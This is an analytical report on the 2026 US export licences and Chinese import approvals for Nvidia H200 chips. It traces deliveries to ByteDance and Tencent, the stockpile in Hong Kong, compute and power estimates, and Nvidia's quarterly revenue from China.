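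The combined total includes 300,000 AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists four AMD approvals of 75,000 chips each, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the internet companies DiDi and Kuaishou. Subtracting these leaves 579,868 Nvidia H200s, the same figure given for Nvidia alone in Mark's *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 H200s, the search company Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The remaining 307,868 were for other buyers.

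These records are better evidence for the 75,000 cap than any press report, at least as of May. They don't rule out a later increase to the 100,000 that the *Financial Times* reported in August. They also show that the cap did not limit a corporate group's total purchases, because ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 comparable chips from AMD through a subsidiary.

Washington had licensed far fewer chips than Nvidia wanted to sell. Tencent's 75,000 H200s were about 17% of the 445,000 in Nvidia's December application. In January, Beijing had conditionally cleared three companies to buy more than 400,000 chips, but their US licences now limited them to a combined 225,000, even if Beijing dropped its conditions. That would still have been a large trade, but none of the chips had shipped by mid-May.

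Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Trump was about to travel to Beijing, and Huang joined the trip late, hoping to break the deadlock. A chip shortage is unlikely to explain the wait, at least for the first orders, since in December Nvidia had expected to fill those from stock.

### "Very few" by mid-July

Two months after the trip, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department became the first American official to say publicly that shipments had begun. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin quotes a longer answer in which Kessler spoke of "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents",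 so he seems to have been counting AMD's chips too.

Kessler gave no number in public, but he said the department had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications and their status. For scale, 5,000 chips would have been less than 1% of the H200s BIS had licensed by 11 May.

The table's figures for orders, plans and Chinese clearances all come from press reports. Most of the others come from American officials and records.

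| Date | What the figure measures | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese orders | more than 2 million | press report |
| 19 December 2025 | Nvidia's US licence application for Tencent | 445,000 | BIS records |
| 24 December 2025 | Nvidia's planned shipments by mid-February | 40,000 to 80,000 | unnamed sources |
| 28 January 2026 | Beijing's conditional clearance for three companies | more than 400,000 | unnamed sources |
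| 24 February 2026 | Sold to China | 0 | Peters, on the record |
| 22 April 2026 | Sold to China | 0 | Lutnick, on the record |
| 11 May 2026 | Licensed by Washington | 579,868 | BIS records |
| 14 May 2026 | Delivered | 0 | unnamed sources |
| 14 July 2026 | Shipped to China, including Hong Kong | "very few" | Kessler, on the record |

On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that Washington had recently approved three more Chinese companies, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. More licences could do little to increase deliveries while the existing ones went almost unused. Larger shipments began only after Beijing gave buyers new guidance that month.

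## July and August 2026: Beijing approves limited imports and the first chips arrive

On 8 July, six days before Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, the technology news site The Information reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of them. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI start-up DeepSeek over the previous few weeks that permission might come soon, according to Reuters' *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*.

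This was at least the third approval from Beijing reported in 2026. Unnamed sources had described conditional clearances in January and approved purchases in March, and Reuters notes that Huang told CNBC around the same time that Nvidia had China's clearance. Months then passed without a delivery. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) therefore said the July plan would not be a done deal "until money and chips start changing hands".

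The July report had some support from other outlets. Feng (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *Game-changer?* that the newspaper's own source had described a plan to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *中兴等三家公司获美批准购买英伟达H200芯片* (2026) that by 14 July some Chinese cloud companies were telling partners and customers they might soon have the chips.

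### How a company applied

Press reports suggest that a company with Washington's permission to buy H200s had to ask the NDRC to approve each purchase separately. The company had to say how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng adds that it had to explain why a Chinese-made chip would not do. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), the review covered all server orders, so a company could not avoid it by buying a Lenovo server with the chips already installed.

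An NDRC approval presumably exempted chips from the January customs block, though Beijing may have lifted the block by then.

The NDRC asks buyers to justify choosing a foreign chip, which becomes harder as Chinese chips improve. An application that succeeded in July 2026 could fail a year later under the same rules. Purchases for inference were probably already hard to justify, since Chinese companies were increasingly running it on domestic hardware.

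### Limits on number and use

In early July, Chinese officials had not decided how many chips to allow. The Information's sources thought the total might be below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. That suggests requests of around 400,000, close to the number that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly had conditional clearance to buy in January. Washington had licensed 579,868 H200s by 11 May, so importing 200,000 would have used about a third of the American approvals.

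Reports of the July guidance don't name Tencent among the companies that officials informed, but Tencent was one of the two that received chips in August. Reports of the US licences in May didn't name DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had no US licence, it could not have bought the chips with NDRC approval alone.

The guidance also limited how buyers could use the H200s. According to Trivium China's summary, the chips were for training only, and companies would use Chinese processors for inference. A November Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), was less strict, saying Beijing wanted companies to "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference. If Trivium's version is right, a company that used an H200 to answer customers' questions would break a condition of its approval, rather than only go against an official preference,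 as in Reuters' version.

A strict version would be hard to apply because modern training involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers to a problem, a program grades them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour the better attempts. Writing the attempts is technically inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. Beijing would presumably count it as training, since no customer sees the output. But the same chips could serve customers the next day, and an official would need access to the company's records to notice.

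The condition also makes the H200 less valuable to buyers, because the chip's larger and faster memory helps most when a model is generating text. A company that used its H200s only for conventional training would benefit less from that memory, although the extra capacity still makes it easier to fit a large model on fewer chips.

According to Trivium China, companies could use the chips only on "public data", which excluded sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers. The first stage of training a chatbot largely fits this limit because it uses text from the web. Refining the chatbot on its users' conversations would break the limit, as would training a recommendation system on what people watch in ByteDance's video apps. The limit makes sense if Beijing feared that American hardware might leak data, since leaking public text would do little harm.

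### What Beijing never published

All these terms come from unnamed people. Beijing has not published a rule on H200 purchases, approval criteria, a list of approved companies or a total. When reporters asked about the July plan, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, said China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of economic issues. Liu did not confirm or deny the plan in the statement, which The Straits Times printed. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters in November.

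Outsiders therefore can't tell which earlier ideas survived. Bloomberg's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) had reported in January that state-owned companies would not be allowed to use the chip. In July Washington licensed a unit of ZTE, which is partly state-owned, to buy H200s. It is unknown whether the ban still existed by then or would have covered ZTE. It is also unknown whether the proposal to make buyers take a fixed ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 survived.

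The secrecy lets Beijing approve a batch for one company, refuse the next one and change the total without announcing a policy that Chinese chipmakers or Washington could hold it to. It also makes it hard for buyers to plan data centres, because they don't know if a second batch will follow.

### Why Beijing eased the restrictions in July

The Information's sources attributed the change to a shortage of AI chips. Chinese demand had risen faster than supply, and Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai whom Feng interviewed, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Other analysts in the same article described a compromise that would ease a temporary bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers worked on better products. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* had already reported signs that local suppliers could not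 keep up with demand.

Diplomacy is another possible motive, but the import conditions fit the shortage explanation better. Trivium China points out that limited imports would let Trump claim a success while Beijing gave up little. A government that wanted only to please Trump, though, would not need to specify that the chips be used for training or ask each buyer why a local chip would not do. Those conditions direct the foreign chips to the work that Chinese hardware did worst. Diplomacy may still have affected the timing.

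### The *Financial Times* report of 18 August

The chips' arrival became public on Tuesday 18 August, when Zijing Wu of the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks", according to two people with knowledge of the matter. A few other Chinese technology groups could soon obtain approval for shipments of similar size, according to Tanna's (2026) summary of the article for Reuters, *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*.

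Lenovo and at least one other Nvidia partner had told Chinese customers the week before that they could resume orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. The sellers evidently expected to deliver, though each order still needed the NDRC's approval. Nvidia still had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, so the 20,000 delivered chips equaled about 4% of that stock.

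The report is consistent with Kessler's testimony of 14 July if most of the chips were exported after he spoke. It came five weeks later, so "recent weeks" could easily refer to the time since the testimony. Kessler was counting exports and the *Financial Times* was counting chips received, so some of the chips may also have left the United States before he spoke and reached the buyers afterwards. It is less likely that all 20,000 had been exported by 14 July, unless he considered that number "very few".

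Reuters could not verify the report at the time. Dozens of outlets repeated the story over the following days, but most of their articles trace back to the same two unnamed people and add little to its reliability.

On 6 November, Reuters also reported independently, citing three people, that China had allowed some H200s to enter in recent months. One of them said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, the same number as in the August batch. That several companies had received chips suggests that some of the further approvals the *Financial Times* expected had been granted.

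Reuters did not say which companies had received the batches, so the names of the first two recipients still come only from the August report. ByteDance and Tencent did not respond to Reuters. The batch size comes from one person, who might also have spoken to the *Financial Times*. Even so, two news organisations reported the same pattern almost three months apart, and it is reasonable to accept that the deliveries took place.

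All three of Reuters' sources said that Beijing had not yet approved large-volume imports. Three people also said that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many. The mainland may therefore hold more H200s than the NDRC has approved.

### Did the chips enter the mainland?

Reports disagree on where the 20,000 chips went. The Next Web doubted that they had reached the mainland. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* said that the chips could go only as far as Hong Kong and that companies could use them only there.

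The disagreement seems to come from confusing two permissions. According to the *Financial Times*, Beijing let small batches into the mainland, but wanted companies to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed outside the mainland and told them they could use those in Hong Kong. The Asia Business Daily presents Hong Kong as an option in addition to the limited quantity that could enter the mainland. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, also describes imports into the mainland. Applying the Hong Kong condition to every chip would lead to BGR's conclusion.

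The clearest evidence is *Sources*, the news aggregator Techmeme's summary of the article, which describes ByteDance and Tencent as receiving the chips "at their mainland China facilities". This makes the Hong Kong reading very unlikely, at least as an account of what the *Financial Times* reported.

Kessler's testimony doesn't show whether the chips reached the mainland, because he counted China and Hong Kong together. But Reuters' three sources in November distinguished chips that had been allowed in from a much larger number waiting in Hong Kong, so the first batches very probably entered the mainland. No customs record or statement from either company has confirmed this.

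### Is the licensed allowance 75,000 or 100,000?

The sources also disagree about how many H200s each company could buy under its US export licence. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) introduced the lower figure on 2 March, when the administration was still only discussing a cap. The BIS records confirm the 75,000 cap for May.

Only the *Financial Times* is known to have reported 100,000 from its own sources. The Next Web noted in August that no source had documented an increase. Washington may have raised the cap between May and August without announcing it, or the newspaper's sources may have been rounding or describing an application. Adding the AMD chips licensed to ByteDance's and Tencent's subsidiaries would bring each group's total to 150,000, not 100,000.

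Bloomberg's March report shows that the terms changed at least once. It said officials wanted purchases of AMD's MI325 to count towards the same cap of 75,000. The AMD approvals in May came on top of the H200s, so BIS had either dropped the shared cap or treated a subsidiary as a separate customer.

The question remains open for August, but it made little difference to the first deliveries, because 10,000 chips are 13% of the lower allowance and 10% of the higher one.

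### What 10,000 H200s can compute

At 16 bits, a common format for training, the 1,250 servers that hold one batch have a combined peak speed of

10,000 × 990 trillion = 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second.

No company gets that speed in practice. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and a large training run also stops whenever hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as the H200. At an assumed 40%, the batch would perform this many operations in 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds:

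9.9 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25.

This is the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A company that trained mostly at 8 bits could in principle double the result, although parts of the calculation usually need the longer format.

For comparison, the computation behind a model can be estimated from its size and its training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word-fragment of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments:

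6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

The table shows how long 10,000 H200s would take to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and three other models, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, and Meta published the figure for its own model.

| Model | Developer and release | Training operations | Time on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
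| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 10 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | just under 4 months |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | about 4 years |

A single batch could thus match the computation used to train a leading model from 2023 or 2024 within months, but not the computation used for one of the largest models from 2025. Grok 4 was already more than a year old when the chips arrived, and the strongest American models of 2026 may well have used more computation than it did, though their developers generally don't publish the figure.

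The row for DeepSeek-V3 shows why even a small batch was useful. DeepSeek trained that model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for China, and it competed with much more expensive models. Developers also need chips for many smaller experiments before a large training run. Ten thousand H200s would let a team run experiments at close to DeepSeek-V3's full scale about three times a month.

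Under the licensed allowance, a company with 75,000 chips in one cluster could have matched Grok 4's computation in about six and a half months, and one with 100,000 in just under five. Splitting the chips between the mainland and Hong Kong would slow the work somewhat, because chips working on one model must constantly exchange results, which takes longer over long distances.

### The batch beside the buyers' other chips

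Neither ByteDance nor Tencent publishes the size of its computing fleet, but the research firm Omdia estimated that each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. A batch of 10,000 H200s is about 4% of that number, but an H200 is about six times as powerful as an H20, so the batch was equal to about 60,000 H20s. That is roughly a quarter of the computing power one company bought from Nvidia in 2024 if all the chips were H20s, and less if some were more powerful. The batch's share of either company's whole fleet was certainly smaller, because both had had more than a year and a half to add other hardware by August 2026.

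Their later orders suggest much larger plans. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export rules. Their combined list price was above $35 billion. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the 20,000 H200s would have cost $600 million, less than 2% of the list price of the later orders.

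Scarcity drove up the price of H200s in mainland China. According to one of Reuters' sources, by the end of October a seller there was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, the 1,250 servers in one batch would cost more than 7.5 billion yuan. NDRC approval was therefore valuable in itself, because a company with both permissions could buy from Nvidia or a licensed distributor instead of the unofficial market.

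The batch looks small compared with the data centres being built in the United States. The Straits Times noted in July that one data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. A Blackwell processor does 16-bit arithmetic a little more than twice as fast as an H200, so the 10,000 chips that ByteDance received had about 1% of the computing power of such a site.

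## August to November 2026: why most of the chips stayed in Hong Kong

Beijing let only a small part of the trade onto the mainland, in batches of 10,000 chips. A company licensed to buy up to 75,000 chips that had received one batch could either keep the other 65,000 outside the mainland or not buy them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources, thirty times as many as ByteDance and Tencent together had received in the summer.

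### What Beijing asked for

The *Financial Times* article that revealed the deliveries also revealed that Beijing had demanded companies keep most of their H200s off the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators offered Hong Kong as the alternative, and the companies' US export licences also covered using the chips there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. No report gives a figure for "most" or describes a penalty for a company that brings in too many.

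The buyers weren't happy with the offer. The Asia Business Daily quotes an unnamed source who called it a dilemma because everyone needed the chips but it was "difficult to find ways to use them in Hong Kong". The source hoped that Beijing would gradually relax the controls.

Hong Kong was a natural choice because it lies outside the mainland's customs border and its freight companies already handle large numbers of chips. More than half of China's chip imports pass through the city, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web.

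### Why the chips could not easily go elsewhere

A data centre in Malaysia or Singapore would also have kept the chips off the mainland, but American law made that difficult, because since November 2023 the licence requirement had applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated. In January 2025 the Biden administration made this requirement part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under which exports to nearly the whole world needed a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new parts of that rule, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

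On 31 May 2026 the agency answered that it had not. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters still need a licence to supply such companies anywhere outside the United States. "Until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had.

BIS dates the licence requirement in the guidance to 2023, and exports to Hong Kong needed a licence in any case. The text therefore doesn't support The Next Web's description of the guidance as extending the requirement and closing a loophole for Hong Kong data centres. The guidance mattered more for Chinese subsidiaries in third countries, where BIS was unlikely to license an H200, so it made Hong Kong more attractive by comparison.

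### Using a Hong Kong chip from the mainland

An engineer in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Hong Kong by copying the training data there, starting the program over a network link and later copying the finished weights back. The heavy traffic, in which thousands of chips exchange partial results many times a minute, stays inside the data center.

Little data has to cross the border. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. At an assumed four bytes each, that is about 59 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line would carry in about 13 hours. The finished model has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each would take nine minutes to send back over the same line. Both transfers are short compared with the weeks that training takes.

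Distance is not much of an obstacle to inference either. Beijing is about 2,000 kilometres from Hong Kong, and light in an optical fibre makes the round trip in roughly 20 milliseconds, a delay that a chatbot's user would not notice.

Data law is a bigger obstacle. A service for mainland customers would have to send their messages to Hong Kong, which mainland rules treat as a cross-boundary transfer. In December 2023, the mainland and Hong Kong introduced a standard contract to make such transfers easier, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Enhancing Hong Kong's computing power to dovetail with National 15th Five-Year Plan*. The contract covers personal data from mainland cities in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong province. That area includes Shenzhen, where Tencent is based, but not Beijing, where ByteDance is based. In July, the Chinese government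 restricted imported H200s to training on public data, but no report says whether this also applied to H200s in Hong Kong.

Using these chips from the mainland did not by itself bypass American law. American officials usually worry that remote access will let a Chinese company rent chips abroad that it is not allowed to buy, such as Blackwell. An H200 in a Tencent data centre in Hong Kong would already have a licence naming Tencent. The Next Web reported in August that BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies rent chips they are not allowed to own. New American rules covered the subject in November.

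### Does the condition protect Chinese chipmakers?

If remote use is this easy, keeping H200s in Hong Kong should do little to help Chinese chipmakers. If ByteDance chose H200s over domestic chips to train a model, it would lose almost nothing by using them in Hong Kong rather than Beijing, and the domestic supplier would lose the order either way.

ByteDance's engineers would also keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, which doesn't run on Chinese chips without extra work. A chipmaker such as Huawei needs engineers to learn its own tools and fix their faults, which they won't do while logged in to an Nvidia cluster. This is perhaps the most serious weakness of the condition, because engineers' habits and software last longer than any one order of chips.

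The condition offers better protection in inference and in the building of mainland data centres. A company that can't easily send its customers' data to Hong Kong needs chips on the mainland to serve them. Beijing drafted a plan in June for $295 billion of domestic AI data centres, according to The Next Web. H200s kept in Hong Kong can't be used in those centres, so their builders need other chips.

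MERICS reports that smaller Chinese companies with less pressing needs were moving towards domestic hardware, partly because it was unclear what Beijing would allow. Tencent can lease a data hall in Hong Kong and hire people to run it, but a start-up that needs 200 chips will probably find it simpler to rent Chinese ones on the mainland.

But the condition works mainly because Hong Kong has too little room for the chips, a limit Beijing didn't have to arrange. If the city could run 600,000 H200s, Chinese companies could do most of their training there, and the condition would do little to protect China's chipmakers from the competition.

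### How much power the chips would need

Nvidia's *DGX H200* specification gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s. The chips themselves account for 5.6 kilowatts, and the ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans use the rest. For one batch of 10,000 chips:

10,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 12,750 kW, or 12.75 MW

All of that electricity ends up as heat, which the building has to remove. Engineers measure the extra load by power usage effectiveness, or PUE: the electricity a data centre uses in total, divided by the electricity its computers use. The Green Earth's *Hong Kong Data Center Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Study* (2026), by a local environmental group, assumes a PUE of 1.3 for a large new site in the city. The batch would then need

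12.75 MW × 1.3 ≈ 16.6 MW.

The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers. It compares the servers with Hong Kong's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which The Green Earth gives as 581 megawatts, citing industry estimates. That figure counts only the computers, so the comparison leaves out cooling. The last column includes cooling and compares the servers with the city's average electricity consumption, about 5,200 megawatts. *Hong Kong Energy End-use Data 2025* (2025), the official statistics of the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, puts total use in 2023 at 163,897 terajoules, which gives that average.

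| H200s | Servers | Power for servers | Power with cooling | Share of data-centre capacity | Share of city's average electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 12.75 MW | 16.6 MW | 2% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 127.5 MW | 166 MW | 22% | 3% |
| 600,000 | 75,000 | 765 MW | 995 MW | 132% | 19% |

Real consumption would be somewhat lower, because servers seldom run at their maximum, although network switches and storage would add to it.

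Hong Kong's data centres could not have run the whole stockpile even if every bank, cloud company and government office had moved out. One company's full allowance of 75,000 chips might have fit, but its servers would have needed about 96 megawatts, a sixth of the city's data-centre capacity, and several companies had such allowances.

Hong Kong can't power all the chips in the combined allowances, but it can power a single batch. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which says the city can't power the chips, is therefore too strong for a single batch. Yu (2026), in *Hong Kong data centres outpace global average for carbon footprint*, counts 61 data centres in the city, so the average one can run less than 10 megawatts of computers, which is not enough for a batch of 10,000 H200s.

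### Is the shortage one of electricity or of buildings?

Official consumption figures suggest that Hong Kong's existing data centres had enough spare capacity for at least the first tens of thousands of chips. The data centres used 7,131 terajoules in 2023, an average of 226 megawatts including cooling, and their consumption grew by 12% that year. At the same rate, it would have reached about 285 megawatts in 2025. The computers alone would have used roughly 220 megawatts of that, well under half of the 581 megawatts of capacity.

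Part of the difference is power that customers have reserved and paid for but often don't draw, which the landlord can't rent to anyone else. Much of the existing space also probably doesn't suit AI servers. According to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, part of a design guide for the H100 version of the server, operators typically put four in a rack, the metal cabinet that holds the machines. A rack of four needs about 41 kilowatts, but many older data centres provide only 5 to 10 per rack. An operator can spread the servers out, but a rack limited to 8 kilowatts can't run even one of them at full power.

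Cooling sets a similar limit. Nvidia rates the heat output of the H100 server at 38,557 British thermal units an hour, about as much as eleven one-kilowatt room heaters. A full rack holds four such servers, so a building designed to host office email and websites needs new pipes or fans before it can take many racks.

Electricity becomes the harder problem as the numbers grow. Xu (2026), in *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought*, writes that the city has consumed more electricity than it generates since 1994 and that its grid is ageing. The shortfall exceeds 1,500 kilowatt-hours per person a year, about a quarter of all consumption, and Hong Kong covers it with imports, including nuclear power from Daya Bay on the mainland. Xu recommends putting many of the data centres in mainland cities such as Huizhou, where power is more plentiful. That might help Hong Kong's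 grid, but it wouldn't help an H200 buyer, because Huizhou is on the mainland side of the customs border.

The Hong Kong Government is more confident. In *Electricity power planning for Northern Metropolis*, it points out that the two power companies have a contractual duty to meet demand, including from technology companies, and it expects a stronger link for clean electricity from the mainland by the end of 2026. The two positions are compatible, because Hong Kong can buy more electricity within a year or so, but a data centre also needs a substation and cables to its own site, which take longer to build.

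### New data centres will come too late for the H200

According to The Green Earth, about 671 megawatts of further capacity was being planned or built in early 2026, enough to more than double the total if all of it is built. The largest project is Sandy Ridge, a site near the border with Shenzhen with a power demand of 220 megawatts. An eight-chip server draws at most 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so the site could run about 170,000 H200s. The government expects it to open in 2029.

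Sandy Ridge should provide 180,000 petaflops by 2032. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The government says this is 36 times Hong Kong's current computing power, which must therefore be about 5,000 petaflops. ByteDance's summer delivery of 10,000 H200s alone had a peak speed of 9,900 petaflops at 16 bits, about twice the government's figure for the whole city. The government doesn't specify the number format, but it probably assumed something similar, since 170,000 H200s would provide 168,000 petaflops at 16 bits.

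Even the 2029 date depends on financing. China Money Network's *Hong Kong’s Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026) reports that the auction for Sandy Ridge drew one bid, from the mainland company Range Intelligent. In September 2026 Range was seeking about HK$20 billion in loans, and bankers doubted its plans and its ability to repay. North American investors were looking elsewhere, which left the city's new data centres dependent on demand from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

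This makes it hard for either side to commit, because developers need tenants who will stay for years and the tenants don't know whether Beijing will still want their chips in Hong Kong next year. The data centres that could open sooner are much smaller than Sandy Ridge. The first phase of MEGA IDC, which its owner SUNeVision describes as part of Hong Kong's largest data centre, has 50 megawatts of power. If that includes cooling, the building could run about 30,000 H200s and nothing else. SUNeVision planned to complete a second phase in 2026 or 2027.

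### Half a million chips in August, 600,000 in November

Stored chips use no electricity, so none of these limits applies to them. Based on the dimensions Nvidia gives for the H100 version, 75,000 servers would take up about 11,500 cubic metres, or around 170 forty-foot shipping containers, not counting packing material. A port like Hong Kong's can store that much in a warehouse. The chips would take up much less space if they were not yet in servers, but no report says which form they were in.

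Reuters described the 600,000 chips as awaiting shipment to the mainland, although Beijing allowed companies to run them in Hong Kong. Some companies may have done so, but no report gives the number of H200s running there. A company waiting for Beijing to let its chips into the mainland had a reason not to install them in Hong Kong, because it would have to pay to remove them later.

Nvidia had a stock of about 500,000 H200s in August, and 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November. These figures don't show that a single stock grew by 100,000, because the August reports don't give the location of Nvidia's chips and the November report doesn't identify who owned the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters.

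The two stocks probably overlap a great deal, since they are similar in size and were meant for the same market. If they were entirely separate, Nvidia and its customers would have held 1.1 million H200s that were made for China but could not enter it, nearly twice the number Washington had licensed by May. A stockpile of about 600,000 fits the May licences and the few that followed in July, if nearly every approved chip had been shipped.

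The timing is harder to explain. If Kessler's "very few" on 14 July was accurate, almost the whole stockpile reached Hong Kong in the 115 days before the Reuters report, at more than 5,000 chips a day. Nvidia could have moved 600,000 chips in that time, but it would have paid a non-refundable tariff on goods that Beijing was refusing to admit. At the assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the tariff would have come to $4.5 billion. The stockpile total comes from two unnamed people and deserves less confidence than the finding that Beijing was still holding back large imports.

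Whoever owned the chips was bearing the cost of the delay. For Chinese companies to have bought all 600,000, at least eight would have had to use their full allowance if it was 75,000 chips each, or at least six if it was 100,000. That seems unlikely for buyers who couldn't import most of the chips and had nowhere to run them. More likely, Nvidia or distributors such as Lenovo still owned a large part of the stock and were waiting for orders that the NDRC would approve. A completed sale would also be hard to miss in Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would bring in $18 billion.

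### Prices on the mainland

While most of the chips stayed in Hong Kong, the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October. Sellers there were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that the H200 price of 6 million yuan was a quote, which doesn't show that anyone paid it. The article also cites a Chinese university's public procurement notice, which listed two single H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each on 21 October. Eight at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. The comparison is loose, because the cards are a version for ordinary servers and the quote also covers the rest of the machine. It suggests that 6 million yuan was towards the upper end of the market,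 though still a sign of scarcity.

The increase came even though Washington had eased its controls in the meantime. Beijing's refusal kept nearly all the licensed chips off the mainland while demand for computing power grew. Chips probably also became harder to get indirectly. The Next Web reports that in July Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers.

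High H200 prices help protect Chinese chipmakers, which the Hong Kong condition does badly. A Chinese chip that looks like poor value beside an H200 at 250,000 yuan, an eighth of the server price in late 2025, looks better when the H200 costs three times as much. Economists would expect this effect from any import quota, a limit on how much of a product may enter a country. Under Beijing's unpublished quota, the extra money went to whoever already had a server to sell on the mainland, whereas a tariff would have sent it to the Chinese state.

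## August to November 2026: what the shipments earned Nvidia

Most figures for H200 deliveries and stocks come from unnamed sources. Nvidia's revenue is better documented, because a listed American company must publish it every quarter and can face penalties for false figures. Nvidia sold less than $0.9 billion of H200s to Chinese customers in the quarter ended 26 July 2026, and $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October. Its forecasts for both quarters assumed no such sales.

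### Leaving China out of the outlook

On 26 August NVIDIA (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the October quarter, plus or minus 2%, and said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook." Colette Kress, the finance chief, repeated this to investors that day in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and gave "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty" as the reason.

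Nvidia's outlook assumed no revenue from China, but the company was still filling Chinese orders. Kress had just told the same investors that Nvidia had shipped H200s to customers based in China in the July quarter, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. The outlook included only revenue that Nvidia was willing to count on in advance.

Nvidia had already used the same sentence in its February outlook and in its May forecast for the July quarter, the quarter in which the first H200s went to China. The sentence is therefore poor evidence of what the company privately expected to sell.

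The table compares each outlook with the result, in billions of dollars. The April entry for China relies on Lutnick's testimony of 22 April that Nvidia had exported no H200s there.

| Quarter ended | Outlook | Actual revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 | none known |
| July 2026 | 91.0 | 96.2 | less than 0.9 |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | 2.4 |
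| January 2027 | 130.0 | not yet reported | none assumed |

Nvidia beat its forecast in all three completed quarters, and China was not the main reason. Without the $2.4 billion from China, revenue for the October quarter would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range, about $110.2 billion.

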